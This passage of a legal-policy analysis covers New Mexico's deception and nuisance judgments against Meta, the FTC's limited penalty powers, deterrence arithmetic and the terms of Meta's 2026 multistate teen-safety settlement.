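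This claim required much more proof of harm than the deception claim had. One state expert estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Three expert witnesses for Meta replied that scientific studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm. The judge found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole, but an appeals court could reasonably be more cautious about the 21% estimate. The deception verdict does not depend on that dispute, because jurors only had to decide what Meta had told young people or kept from them, and how many had used the platforms as a result.

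On 6 August Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). Biedscheid cut the state's proposed 15-year program to five years and reduced the amount because other companies shared responsibility. He also refused to make Meta pay for new clinics and hospitals.

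Meta also has to change how Facebook and Instagram treat New Mexico users for five years. Among other things, it must:

- stop recommending the accounts of under-18s to adults they are not connected to, and stop those adults from messaging them
- ask for proof of age from users its systems predict are under 13, and mark accounts for deletion if it gets none within 30 days
- have a person review every report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours
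- turn off most push notifications for under-18s at night and during school hours
- limit under-18s to 90 hours a month across the two services
- hide "like" counts from under-18s unless a parent agrees to show them
- prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexual conversations with under-18s

The ban on messages from unconnected adults closely matches what Meta's help pages had long told parents. Before August, the state had to prove that such a claim was misleading and that Meta had acted willfully. Now it only has to show that an unconnected adult's message got through, and it can ask the judge for penalties. Some of the other orders match changes Meta had already made, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

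The chatbot order is the most relevant to AI developers. Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, but when the subject turned to chatbots, the judge wrote, it expressed "exasperated surprise" that people were not using them as intended. He concluded that mischievous and malicious use could reasonably be expected. Courts will probably have little sympathy for a developer that describes a safeguard as if users will cooperate with it.

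The state did not get everything it wanted. Biedscheid refused to order any changes to Meta's algorithms, calling the state's proposals "vague and aspirational". He left autoplay and infinite scroll alone, partly because competitors use them too and only Meta was in court. End-to-end encryption prevents even the service from reading messages. Biedscheid ordered Meta to keep it off Instagram but refused to prohibit it on Facebook or WhatsApp. The state also wanted an independent child safety monitor, but he thought its plan would let the monitor set the standards as well as check whether Meta met them.

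He largely adopted Meta's proposals for age checks, though he called them "far from ideal or sufficient". Young teenagers rarely have identification, and he concluded that COPPA prevented him from making Meta collect data from children, even to find out how old they are. He thought the solution had to come from lawmakers or the executive branch. The New Mexico Department of Justice has since recommended that the state legislature require age verification.

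### Why a company's own words are easier to reach

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from most liability for what their users post. New Mexico's courts apply that protection only if the defendant is an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else provided that information.

If Zuckerberg tells parents that Instagram protects teenagers, and it does not, the answer to the third question is no, because the information came from Meta. The answer to the second question also favors the regulator, because the duty not to mislead customers also applies to companies that publish nothing, such as a razor seller. Meta could comply by correcting the statement, without removing or reordering any posts.

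An order to change an algorithm is different because the algorithm determines which users' posts appear and in what order. Biedscheid thought the state's algorithm proposals would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. He had similar concerns about autoplay and infinite scroll because they affect how people see content. He was willing to restrict push notifications and "like" counts because they have much less to do with content.

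The boundary is less clear for omissions. If a state complains that Meta failed to warn teenagers about posts promoting suicide, Meta can say that the danger comes from what other people wrote. The state can reply that it objects to Meta's misleading description of the service, whoever wrote the posts. That reply is stronger if Meta has said something reassuring about suicide content than if it has said nothing.

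Biedscheid's formal ruling on Section 230 concerned the nuisance claim, not the deception claim. He found no binding decision on a comparable case and relied on rulings by courts elsewhere, including a 2021 federal appeals decision that Section 230 did not protect Snapchat from a claim over its "Speed Filter". The New Mexico Department of Justice called it the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defense. The ruling may be overturned on appeal. Biedscheid held Meta responsible for the effects of features including infinite scroll and recommendation algorithms but would not order it to change them. Meta can argue that if the law prevents a court from changing a feature, it should also prevent the court from making Meta pay $567 million for the feature's effects.

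The deception verdict doesn't have this weakness. Biedscheid could not regulate some features directly, so he used the verdict to order Meta to explain their risks. At least once a week, Meta must show under-18s a banner linking to safety information. It must also show new teenage users a screen about safe use every day for their first 30 days. The state must approve both. Meta had pointed to its published enforcement reports, but the judge found that they did not correct its earlier misrepresentations.

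The First Amendment also treats a company's statements about its product differently from its editorial choices, because it does not protect misleading commercial speech. After losing the privacy case, Meta said it had a "First Amendment right to manage those platforms". That right may well cover its decisions about which posts to remove, but it does not allow the company to misdescribe its moderation policy.

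Meta has a better argument about what counts as commercial speech. Some of the statements in the privacy case were about hate speech and misinformation, and the company's chief legal officer called the suit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). A chief executive answering a reporter's question about hate speech is not obviously advertising, but he is describing how his company's product works, and people may use it because of what he says. Meta's argument would be weaker for a page written for parents.

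### Twenty-six statements about privacy and other matters

New Mexico filed the privacy case in 2021, before the child safety case, but the privacy case reached a jury later. On 25 September 2026, jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by Facebook and its executives were willfully deceptive. Nine of them concerned the company's response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and others concerned hate speech, violence and misinformation.

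One of the disputed statements was Zuckerberg's 2010 promise that Facebook would never sell users' information to anyone. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury rejected it. Meta maintains that it does not sell user data. The jurors presumably gave "sell" a broader meaning than Meta does, so even an absolute promise can depend on how one word is defined.

Judge Francis Mathew, who set the penalty, found that Facebook kept making its promises after employees had warned that it couldn't keep them. He also quoted a private email about the launch of a privacy change. Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". The email is much better evidence than a general slide about risk, because it concerns the control over their data that Facebook had promised the public.

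The jury counted violations by potential audience. It counted 2.1 million violations, about one for every resident of New Mexico, for each of the 11 statements that appeared in major news outlets. It counted 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users, for each of the 15 made through the company's own channels, such as executives' Facebook posts and earnings calls. The total was 43,899,720 violations. Mathew ruled that the law would justify the maximum penalty for every violation, nearly $219.5 billion in total, and then reduced the penalty to $25 billion.

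| | Child safety case | Privacy case |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury counted | Under-18s who used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks, or who would otherwise have stayed away | Everyone in the state who might have encountered each statement |
| Violations | 75,000 | 43,899,720 |
| Penalty per violation | $5,000 | About $570 |
| Total penalty | $375 million | $25 billion |
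| What the state sought | About $2 billion | $35 billion to $40 billion |

Meta's strongest ground for appeal is probably the number of violations. Its lawyer argued that the state had never shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them. If the court follows the FTC's approach, that argument will not defeat the finding of deception, because a statement only has to be likely to mislead. It is a much better objection to the number of violations, which comes to about 21 for each resident of the state, including infants and people who have never used Facebook.

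Most of the legal experts interviewed for *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) thought the penalty was vulnerable. Peter Ormerod of Villanova University pointed to the lack of proof that any particular person had seen a statement. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University asked how many times the same company can dupe one person. If an appeals court kept Mathew's rate of about $570 per violation but allowed only one violation per resident, the penalty would fall to roughly $1.2 billion. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was less sure that size alone would overturn the judgment, since the law allows a penalty for each willful violation. Meta also argues that a penalty in the billions would violate the constitutional limits on excessive fines, although it told Mathew that up to $3.45 billion could be justified.

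The child safety count should be easier to defend because the jury had to estimate how many young people would have acted differently. The objection about counting the same person twice still has some merit, since the $375 million covers two legal claims about what was probably the same group of teenagers. If appeals courts start to require proof of who saw a statement, regulators will need viewing records, and Meta will hold most of those records for posts on Facebook and Instagram.

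Some of Meta's other points deserve weight in deciding how much it should pay and what it should have to change, but they do much less to show that its statements were true when it made them. Biedscheid accepted that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the case. The state's own witness named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others as contributors to the harm and said that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion. In the privacy case, Facebook's lawyers called the state's evidence outdated and said that in five years it had found only one other data breach.

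Meta has said it will appeal both judgments. Attorney General Torrez expects an appeal in the privacy case to take three or four years, and Mathew has not yet decided whether to order changes or appoint the independent monitor the state wants. Source NM (2026) reported that Torrez said the child safety appeal could take "months, if not years", and that he would ask Biedscheid to make Meta pay in the meantime. If Meta posts an appeal bond, the five-year period for the changes to Facebook and Instagram pauses until the appeal is over.

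## What companies pay

New Mexico could penalize Meta for a first deception, but the FTC can rarely do the same. If the agency sued the maker of the hypothetical messaging app over its filter, it could get an order to stop the false claim, but normally not a fine. Most of the large federal penalties in children's cases have been for collecting children's data without their parents' consent.

### The FTC's limited power to take money

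The FTC can seek civil penalties for deception in three situations:

- the company has broken a final order against it
- the company has broken an FTC rule that defines a particular practice as deceptive, and knew or should have known that the rule prohibited it
- the Commission has already condemned the same practice in a contested case against someone else, and the company actually knew that the practice was unlawful

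The maximum in each situation is $53,088 per violation, the same as under the COPPA Rule, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Each day that a company keeps disobeying an order counts as a separate violation, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. To prove that a company knew a practice was unlawful, the FTC typically shows that it sent the company a copy or summary of the earlier decision. Settlements do not count as decisions for this purpose, so when a company settles over a false safety claim, the FTC gets no ruling to use against other companies.

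Until 2021 the FTC could recover money for consumers more easily, even for a first deception. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction, and many appeals courts had read that to mean courts could also order companies to return money. The FTC used this power against Scott Tucker, whose companies made allegedly deceptive payday loans, and won $1.27 billion. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The Court reasoned that an injunction deals with future conduct, and that Congress had written a separate provision, section 19, for recovering money under stricter conditions.

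Under section 19, the FTC must first obtain a final administrative order against the company, then file a second case in federal court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. That is harder than proving deception alone. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) described section 13(b) as the agency's primary means of getting money for first violations, and mentioned a bill that would have restored that power. The FTC's July 2025 overview of its powers still lists only injunctions under that section.

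Refunds are also an awkward remedy for a false safety claim. Parents pay nothing for Instagram, so there is nothing to refund. Refunds suit a paid chatbot subscription better, but a court would still have to decide how much of the monthly fee was for the safeguard.

### What the penalties in children's cases were for

Congress made COPPA an exception to these limits. The FTC can seek a penalty for each violation of the COPPA Rule, including a company's first, and the Supreme Court's decision did not affect that power.

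In September 2019 Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York. The complaint alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels to show them targeted advertising, without asking their parents. YouTube had also told an advertising company that it had no users under 13, although it had told Mattel that it was the leader in reaching children aged 6 to 11. The payment was for the tracking, not for the statement to the advertising company.

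On 19 December 2022, Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, settled two FTC cases (Axios, *Epic Games fined $520 million in FTC's Fortnite privacy case*, 2022). It agreed to pay a $275 million penalty for collecting children's data without parental consent, and $245 million in refunds for tricking players into making purchases and charging them without authorization. As with these refunds, a company may agree in a settlement to pay money that the FTC could otherwise win only through the slow two-step process.

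The FTC also alleged that Epic had matched children with strangers and left voice and text chat on by default, although employees had urged the company to change the voice setting as early as 2017. Children reported harassment, some of it sexual. The FTC called the default settings unfair, and Epic had to change them, but the $275 million penalty was for the COPPA violations, and the settings brought no separate penalty.

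The FTC's case against Disney concerned videos the company uploaded to YouTube without the "Made for Kids" label. YouTube then collected data from the children watching and used it for targeted advertising. Disney agreed to pay $10 million, and a judge approved the order in December 2025, according to the FTC. Here too, the legal violation was the failure to notify parents and get their consent, although a wrong label is also a kind of false statement.

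The case against Apitor, a Chinese maker of toy robots, was closer to an ordinary case about a false claim. Apitor's privacy policy said that it complied with COPPA, The Record reported, while its app let another company in China collect children's locations. Yet the complaint contained a single count, under COPPA, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The settlement set a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay. Apitor will owe the full amount if it lied about its finances, according to the FTC.

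| Company | Settlement or verdict | Amount | Main ground | Penalty for a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | September 2019 | $170 million | Tracking children without parental consent | No |
| Epic Games | December 2022 | $275 million | Collecting children's data without parental consent | No |
| Epic Games | December 2022 | $245 million in refunds | Misleading purchase buttons and unauthorized charges | Deceptive design, but not a safety claim |
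| Disney | September 2025 | $10 million | Mislabeled videos that led to data collection | No |
| Apitor | September 2025 | $500,000, suspended | Letting another company collect children's locations | No |
| Operators of pornography sites | September 2025 | $15 million, of which $10 million suspended | Failing to block and remove child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual content | Partly |
| Meta (New Mexico) | March 2026 | $375 million | Deception and unconscionable practices | Yes, for half |

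Alston & Bird's *Flurry of FTC Activity Shows Enforcement Emphasis on Youth Protection* (2025) reports that the FTC alleged both unfair and deceptive practices in the case against the pornography sites. The FTC sued jointly with Utah's Division of Consumer Protection, which may explain why such a case produced a penalty at all. The largest recent federal sum was again for alleged COPPA violations, a $400 million settlement with TikTok that the Justice Department (2026) announced in August 2026. A judge rejected the settlement a month later, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026).

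States have nearly the reverse of the FTC's powers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), from the YouTube case, notes that states can sue under COPPA for refunds and a company's illegal gains, but not for civil penalties. For a first offense, the FTC can penalize a company for taking a ten-year-old's data but usually not for lying to her parents about safety, which New Mexico can penalize. An AI developer that makes a false claim about a safeguard, and has no FTC order against it, therefore faces more financial risk from a state than from the FTC.

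The federal sums are also poor evidence of what a court would impose. Chopra noted in 2019 that the government had never taken a children's privacy case in federal court as far as a penalty judgment. Epic's $275 million equals the 2022 maximum for about 5,900 violations, but its game had more than 400 million users worldwide, so the FTC could presumably have alleged many more. By law, the FTC must consider the company's culpability, its record, its ability to pay, the effect on its business and "such other matters as justice may require", which leaves a lot of room for bargaining.

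### When a penalty deters

Suppose that a company cares only about money and is deciding whether to make a false safety claim. Let B be what it gains from the claim, F the penalty, and p the chance that someone catches the company and makes it pay. The penalty deters the company only if

p × F > B

If a company gains 100 from a false claim (B) and has a 0.25 chance of paying a penalty for it (p), the penalty must be more than 400 to outweigh the gain on average. The 0.25 could represent a one-in-two chance that anyone discovers the claim is false, followed by a one-in-two chance that a regulator proves it and collects. A penalty of 150 would exceed the gain and might look severe in a press release, but its expected cost would be only 37.5, so the company would still come out ahead on average.

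The longer a penalty is delayed, the larger it must be to deter a company. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a payment due in five years costs it about 62% as much as the same payment today. A penalty of 400 due in five years therefore has a present value of 248 and an expected cost of 62, well below the gain of 100. To deter the company, the penalty must exceed 100 ÷ 0.25 × 1.1⁵, or about 644. About five years passed between Meta's advertising of its restriction on adults' messages and the New Mexico verdict. If appeals added another four years, the threshold would be about 943, unless the court added interest.

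These figures are also based on a single gain of 100, but a false claim may keep attracting users until someone stops it. If it brings in 100 at the start of each of the five years, the gain is worth about 417 at the outset, and the penalty at the end must exceed roughly 2,690. Delay therefore reduces the present value of the penalty and gives the company longer to profit from the claim.

In another FTC case, in 2012, Google paid a $22.5 million penalty. The agency's upper estimate of Google's gain was $4 million. Ignoring the delay before payment, that penalty would deter a company that thought its chance of having to pay was above about 18%. A penalty equal to the gain would deter only a company that was certain it would have to pay.

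The commissioners disagreed about whether the penalty in the YouTube case was large enough. Simons and Wilson defended the settlement for the majority in *Statement of Joseph J. Simons & Christine S. Wilson* (2019). They agreed with Chopra that a penalty should exceed the illegal gain, and wrote that this one did. Chopra thought Google would still profit, and he wanted a penalty several times the gain.

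Much of the dispute was about what to count. Simons and Wilson counted only advertising revenue from channels that Google actually knew were for children, because the FTC would have to prove that knowledge in court, channel by channel. Chopra estimated the revenue over the full period of the violations. He thought even that might be too low, because it left out what Google saved by not complying and the value of a recommendation system trained on children's viewing. The FTC blacked out his figures, so the public could not judge between the two sides, as The American Prospect complained. The majority's measure is a reasonable guide to what the FTC could have won at trial. Chopra's is better for deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the law will consider everything it stands to gain, whether or not anyone could prove it.

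Simons and Wilson rightly noted, however, that the order required Google to build a system for channel owners to label children's content, which no competitor had to do. That expense should be counted with the penalty, because Google would have avoided it if it had not been caught.

Another commissioner, Noah Phillips, wanted penalties to reflect the harm to consumers (*Separate Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips*, 2019). He cited the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, from which economists derived a standard rule that the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of being caught. If the harm is 40 and the chance of being caught is 0.25, the penalty should be 160. A company that gains 100 would still break the rules, because its expected penalty is only 40. On this theory that is acceptable, because the gain is larger than the harm.

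The rule makes some sense for advertising that pays for children's programs, which Phillips feared the YouTube settlement might reduce. It makes much less sense for false safety claims. A company can stop making a false claim without withdrawing the product, so society loses little if the penalty is high enough to stop the claim altogether.

No multiplier helps if the company cannot pay. If a small developer has only 200 to lose and p is 0.25, a regulator can threaten it with an expected cost of at most 50. Apitor's suspended penalty is an example. One way around this problem is to make executives personally liable, and Chopra complained that the FTC did so at small companies but not at Google.

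### Comparing penalties with revenue

Critics usually compare a penalty with the company's revenue. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, called the $170 million YouTube penalty "paltry" compared with Google's 2018 revenue of nearly $137 billion (Common Dreams, *Advocates Blast 'Paltry' $170 Million Penalty for Google's Violations*, 2019). The penalty was about 0.12% of that revenue. Roth (2022) reports that Fortnite made more than $9 billion in its first two years, and Epic's combined $520 million was nearly 6% of that.

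These percentages show whether a company can afford a penalty, but not whether it still profited from breaking the law after paying. Most of Google's revenue was unrelated to children's channels. Its $22.5 million penalty in 2012 was an even smaller share of its revenue than the YouTube penalty, but more than five times the estimated gain.

Share prices are not a much better guide. Meta was worth about $1.5 trillion at the time of the New Mexico verdict, and its shares rose 5% in early trading afterwards. The Durango Herald took this as a sign that shareholders were shrugging off the news, and they may well have been. But a 5% rise is worth about $75 billion, far more than the roughly $2 billion the state had sought, so relief over the verdict can hardly explain it.

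The penalty should be compared with what the company gained from the claim, but regulators rarely have a figure for that. They would need to know how many families would have stayed away if the company had told the truth, and how much money it made from them. The New Mexico jury's estimate of 37,500 teenagers comes unusually close to supplying the first number. Meta's $375 million penalty amounts to $10,000 for each of them. Even if p were only 0.25, the expected penalty would be $2,500 per teenager, which is more than a free app funded by advertising seems likely to make from each one.

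But Meta made its statements to parents all over the country, and New Mexico has well under 1% of the US population. If teenagers elsewhere would have reacted the same way, the statements affected about 6 million of them, and $375 million is only about $60 each. A severe penalty in one small state may therefore be a weak deterrent nationally. *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times larger* (Hong, 2026) reports that the settlement with 29 states is worth up to $17.1 billion over a decade. That changes the calculation considerably, although the settlement also resolved claims about addictive design, and nobody has said how much of the money is for misleading the public.

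A company caught in a false claim has other costs too. It pays lawyers even if it wins. Parents may stop trusting it, and private plaintiffs may use the regulator's evidence in their own suits. These costs could exceed the penalty, particularly for a company that sells mainly on its reputation for safety. But the company can also gain more than the revenue from misled customers, because it saves the cost of making its claim true. An AI developer that promised to complete certain tests before each release could save weeks in a race with competitors by skipping them, and those weeks might be worth more than any subscriptions it sold because of the promise.

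## What orders require companies to do

Many enforcement cases also end in an order that sets duties for the company for years afterward. Such an order is often more useful to parents than a fine, because a fine does not fix a faulty filter.

### The usual parts of an order

If the FTC won a case over the hypothetical messaging app, the order would almost certainly begin by forbidding the company to misrepresent its filter again. The law already required the company to tell the truth, so the ban's main effect would be to expose it to civil penalties for a second false claim. The ban would not require the company to fix the filter, and the company could comply by deleting the sentence about strangers from its page for parents.

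Regulators therefore often order companies to take specific steps. A company may have to run a compliance program in which named staff test the safeguard and fix any weaknesses they find. It may have to keep test results, complaints and copies of its advertising, so that a regulator who suspects another false claim can investigate without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. It may also have to let an outside assessor check its work.

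If a company collected data unlawfully, an order can require it to delete the data and sometimes any models it trained on them. Deleting only the data would leave the company with much of the benefit, as Chopra implied in his objection in the YouTube case. Losing a model could cost an AI developer far more than a fine. However, deletion suits unlawful data collection much better than false claims about safeguards. If a developer lied about testing a model, the obvious remedy is to make it run the tests.

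An order can also limit whom a company may serve, for instance by barring it from offering an app to anyone under 18. This would solve the messaging app's problem only if the company knew which users were under 18, and the filter failed because the company did not know.

### The limits on teenagers' use of Meta's apps

The states' settlement with Meta includes several of these parts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the Oakland trial. Mealey's reported that it covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The two sides had negotiated for more than two years, with technical experts as well as lawyers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

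Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and block them from both apps between midnight and 6am. Only a supervising parent can loosen either default. Most of these changes are due by late February 2027, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), which goes through the signed agreement and its exhibits. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, hide "like" counts from them by default, and mute most notifications at night and during school hours.

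Messaging, time spent in settings and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours. A teenager who has used up her time on short clips can still watch a 25-minute video, although Meta isn't allowed to suggest it to her. The parties clearly expected teenagers to open second accounts. Accounts that Meta can match to the same person share one allowance, and Meta must keep improving its matching software. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) includes a warning that a determined teenager could probably still find a way around this.

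An advantage of settling is that a company can accept duties that a judge might hesitate to impose. In New Mexico, Judge Biedscheid had refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms or to autoplay. In the settlement, Meta agreed to let teenagers switch off autoplay and choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow.

### Terms with numbers and terms without

The settlement sets figures for how well several of Meta's safeguards must work, which the law of deception does not do. The most exact figures are for age checks. By August 2027, Meta must apply an age check to every user in the participating states. If it licenses another company's method, that method may misclassify as adults no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For methods Meta builds itself, the limits are 7% and 14% in the first year, and 5% and 10% by the end of the second. Accredited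 outside testers must test each method every year.

In a state with 100,000 users aged 13 to 15, a licensed method could treat as many as 3,000 of them as adults and stay within the limit. But the states no longer have to argue about what a reasonable parent would understand by "age checks", because they can compare a test result with the limit. The targets count only teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults, so Meta can meet the targets partly by treating more adults as teenagers.

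The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a requirement that Meta respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. According to PPC Land, Meta has to maintain processes designed to achieve that, for reports in English or Spanish. If Meta missed the target, it could therefore argue that it had designed the processes properly. The target also covers only how quickly Meta responds, not whether its decisions are correct. For example, when New Mexico's decoy account reported a Facebook group, Facebook responded by telling the account to leave the group.

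Meta must also set its own target for the number of under-13 accounts it will remove in the second year, and the auditor tells the states whether the target is reasonable. If Meta misses it, the company must give the states a written explanation and describe the changes it plans to make to its detection model. This duty is measurable but weak. The settlement also lets Meta keep data from under-13s to train the detection model, though not to target advertising. That is nearly the opposite of an order to delete models trained on children's data, but it seems sensible if the model is used only to find under-13s on the platform.

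Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), the company's own account of the deal, gives no comparable figure for protection from strangers. Meta writes that it will continue to restrict "potentially suspicious adults" from contacting teenagers and strengthen its efforts to keep them apart. A state would struggle to prove that Meta had not strengthened its efforts. New Mexico's ban on messages from unconnected adults is much easier to enforce.

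| Term | What Meta must do | What a state would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Stop teenagers after two hours unless a parent allows more | Minutes of use above the limit |
| Night block | Keep teenagers out from midnight to 6am unless a parent allows it | Use during those hours |
| Age checks | Keep errors below set percentages | A test result above the limit |
| Teenagers' reports | Run a process designed to decide 90% within six hours | Slow decisions and probably a badly designed process |
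| Under-13 accounts | Set a target and explain any shortfall | No reasonable target or no explanation |
| Existing content protections | Maintain, review and improve them | That Meta weakened or neglected them |
| Statements about safety features | Not mislead anyone | What a statement meant and that it was misleading |

### The ban on misleading statements

Only the last row of the table concerns statements. The settlement prohibits Meta from making false, misleading or deceptive statements about how well its safety features for teenagers work. The ban applies to statements made on or after 27 August 2026, so it does not cover anything the states had sued over.

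The states cannot enforce the ban as freely as they can bring an ordinary deception case. A majority of a bipartisan committee of up to six attorneys general's offices must agree before anyone enforces this clause, and the states must then give Meta 30 days' notice and a chance to propose a correction. The agreement also expressly excludes the ban from the independent audit, so the auditor can measure whether the interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes reduce teenagers' use but does not check what Meta tells parents about them. If the states may use the auditor's data to check those statements themselves, they will be far better placed than New Mexico was in 2023. Otherwise, they will again have to rely on decoys and leaks.

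One of Meta's promises probably falls outside such a clause. When it announced the settlement, Meta said it would set up an independent research foundation and share data with it from users who consent. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement or the judgment. If Meta never creates it, the settlement probably gives the states no remedy, because the promise is not about how well a safety feature works. A state would need to bring a new case under its consumer protection law and show that the promise mattered to consumers.

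### The auditor and the response to a breach

Meta and the states' committee had to choose an auditor together by 26 October 2026. Meta pays the auditor, who can interview its staff, inspect its systems and see raw data and internal documents. Meta can black out privileged material, but it has to describe what it withheld and why. Given the disputes over privilege in Oakland and Washington, this exception looks like the most obvious weak point in the auditor's access.

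The auditor reports once a year, after giving Meta 30 days to comment on a draft. The public gets only an executive summary without confidential information. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, said the public is therefore unlikely to see the actual data (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). This makes the audit much less useful to parents than to the states.

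If the auditor finds a material gap, Meta has 30 days to prepare a plan to correct it. It must then get the auditor's approval and start work within 90 days of the finding. The auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. The agreement is part of a federal judgment, so the states can ultimately take a breach to the judge, but Meta's first expense when the auditor finds a breach is likely to be fixing it. By the previous section's reasoning about deterrence, that gives a company little reason to find the gap itself.

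The duties also end at different times. Most last ten years, as Meta says, but the daily limit and the night block last only five unless Meta's competitors adopt similar rules. The auditor's term ends 120 days after the fifth final report, probably in 2032. Most of the remaining duties run until August 2036, so there may be about four years when nobody outside Meta routinely checks them.

### What Meta pays

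Meta owes the states ten guaranteed installments. The first was due by 26 September 2026, and the other nine are due each January from 2027 through 2035. The states get a second set of payments only if Meta's competitors meet certain conditions.

| Payment | Schedule | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed installments | Ten of about $1.166 billion | $11.66 billion |
| Conditional installments | Up to ten of about $502 million | $5.02 billion |
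| Separate complaints about sharing Facebook users' information | Once, by 26 September 2026 | $459 million |
| States' costs | Once, by 26 September 2026 | $75 million |

Meta will therefore pay between $12.19 billion and $17.21 billion. The states' figure of $17.1 billion seems to leave out the payment for their costs. The Alabama Attorney General's Office calls the agreement the largest state consumer protection settlement in history outside the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reported that Meta's own total of about $18 billion apparently includes money for Texas. Texas made a separate agreement, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

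Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. One guaranteed installment is 0.58% of that, or about two days of revenue. If the conditional installment is also due, the annual payment is $1.67 billion, which is 0.83% of revenue, or about three days' worth. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) rounds this up slightly to 1%. Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta settlement reaches the features, not the engine* puts the payments at roughly ten days of profit a year.

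Meta's payments are higher at the start than on average. Between September 2026 and mid-January 2027, it owes two installments and both single payments, about $2.87 billion in total, or 1.4% of its 2025 revenue. The states must identify at least half of the money as restitution for tax purposes. If that lets Meta deduct half the total at the 21% federal rate, its after-tax cost falls by about a tenth.

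New Jersey will receive at least $525 million over the life of the agreement. New Mexico, with less than a quarter as many people, won $942 million in its child safety case alone. But New Mexico may wait years for appeals courts to decide how much of that it can keep, while New Jersey's first payment was due within a month. The four states at trial in Oakland had been seeking roughly $200 billion (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). That figure is a poor measure of what they gave up, because such large penalties are vulnerable on appeal.

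### The share that depends on competitors

According to Meta's announcement, it will pay the remaining money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays an amount matching the conditional share. The agreement itself also requires Snap to adopt equivalent limits, but only companies with annual profits above $10 billion must pay. If the conditions are never met in a state, Meta keeps that state's share.

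Stricter rules for Meta also depend on all three competitors adopting equivalent limits. Once they do, Meta's night block lengthens to 10pm to 7am and its daily limit falls to 60 minutes for each app. The total across Meta's apps stays at two hours, so a teenager can still spend an hour on Instagram and an hour on Facebook, although California's attorney general described the change as a drop to one hour.

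The arrangement gives the states a $5 billion incentive to pursue Meta's competitors. That may help children, since a teenager who reaches the time limit on Instagram can open TikTok. It also helps Meta, which would otherwise lose teenagers to services without limits. Calvert lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms, and another clause supports that criticism. If a state later gives Snap, TikTok or YouTube easier terms on age checks, time limits or auditing, it must ease Meta's terms to match. A state that wants to settle a weak case against Snap may therefore have to loosen its order against Meta.

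### Objections to the settlement

Florida did not join the agreement, which listed it among the states that still could. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payment "peanuts" given the harm to children. That is understandable given the company's revenue, but it is less persuasive as an objection to the order. A larger payment would not by itself make Instagram safer for a child in Florida, and the limits on teenagers' use apply only in the participating states.

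New Mexico's attorney general, Torrez, objected to the duties. He told Fortune (2026) that he had hoped for a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors, and for stronger safeguards against adults who target minors. A court in his state had ordered both. His complaint seems the more serious one, because both protections address some of the worst harms in the New Mexico case and neither depends on a parent changing a setting.

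Others think the settlement leaves the addictive parts of the apps in place. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not address infinite scroll. The Knight-Georgetown Institute welcomed the default time limits but criticized leaving personalized feeds on unless a teenager or parent switches them off, because opt-in tools often protect few of the young people who need them. Meta can also truthfully advertise to parents that teenagers may choose a chronological feed, even if almost none of them do.

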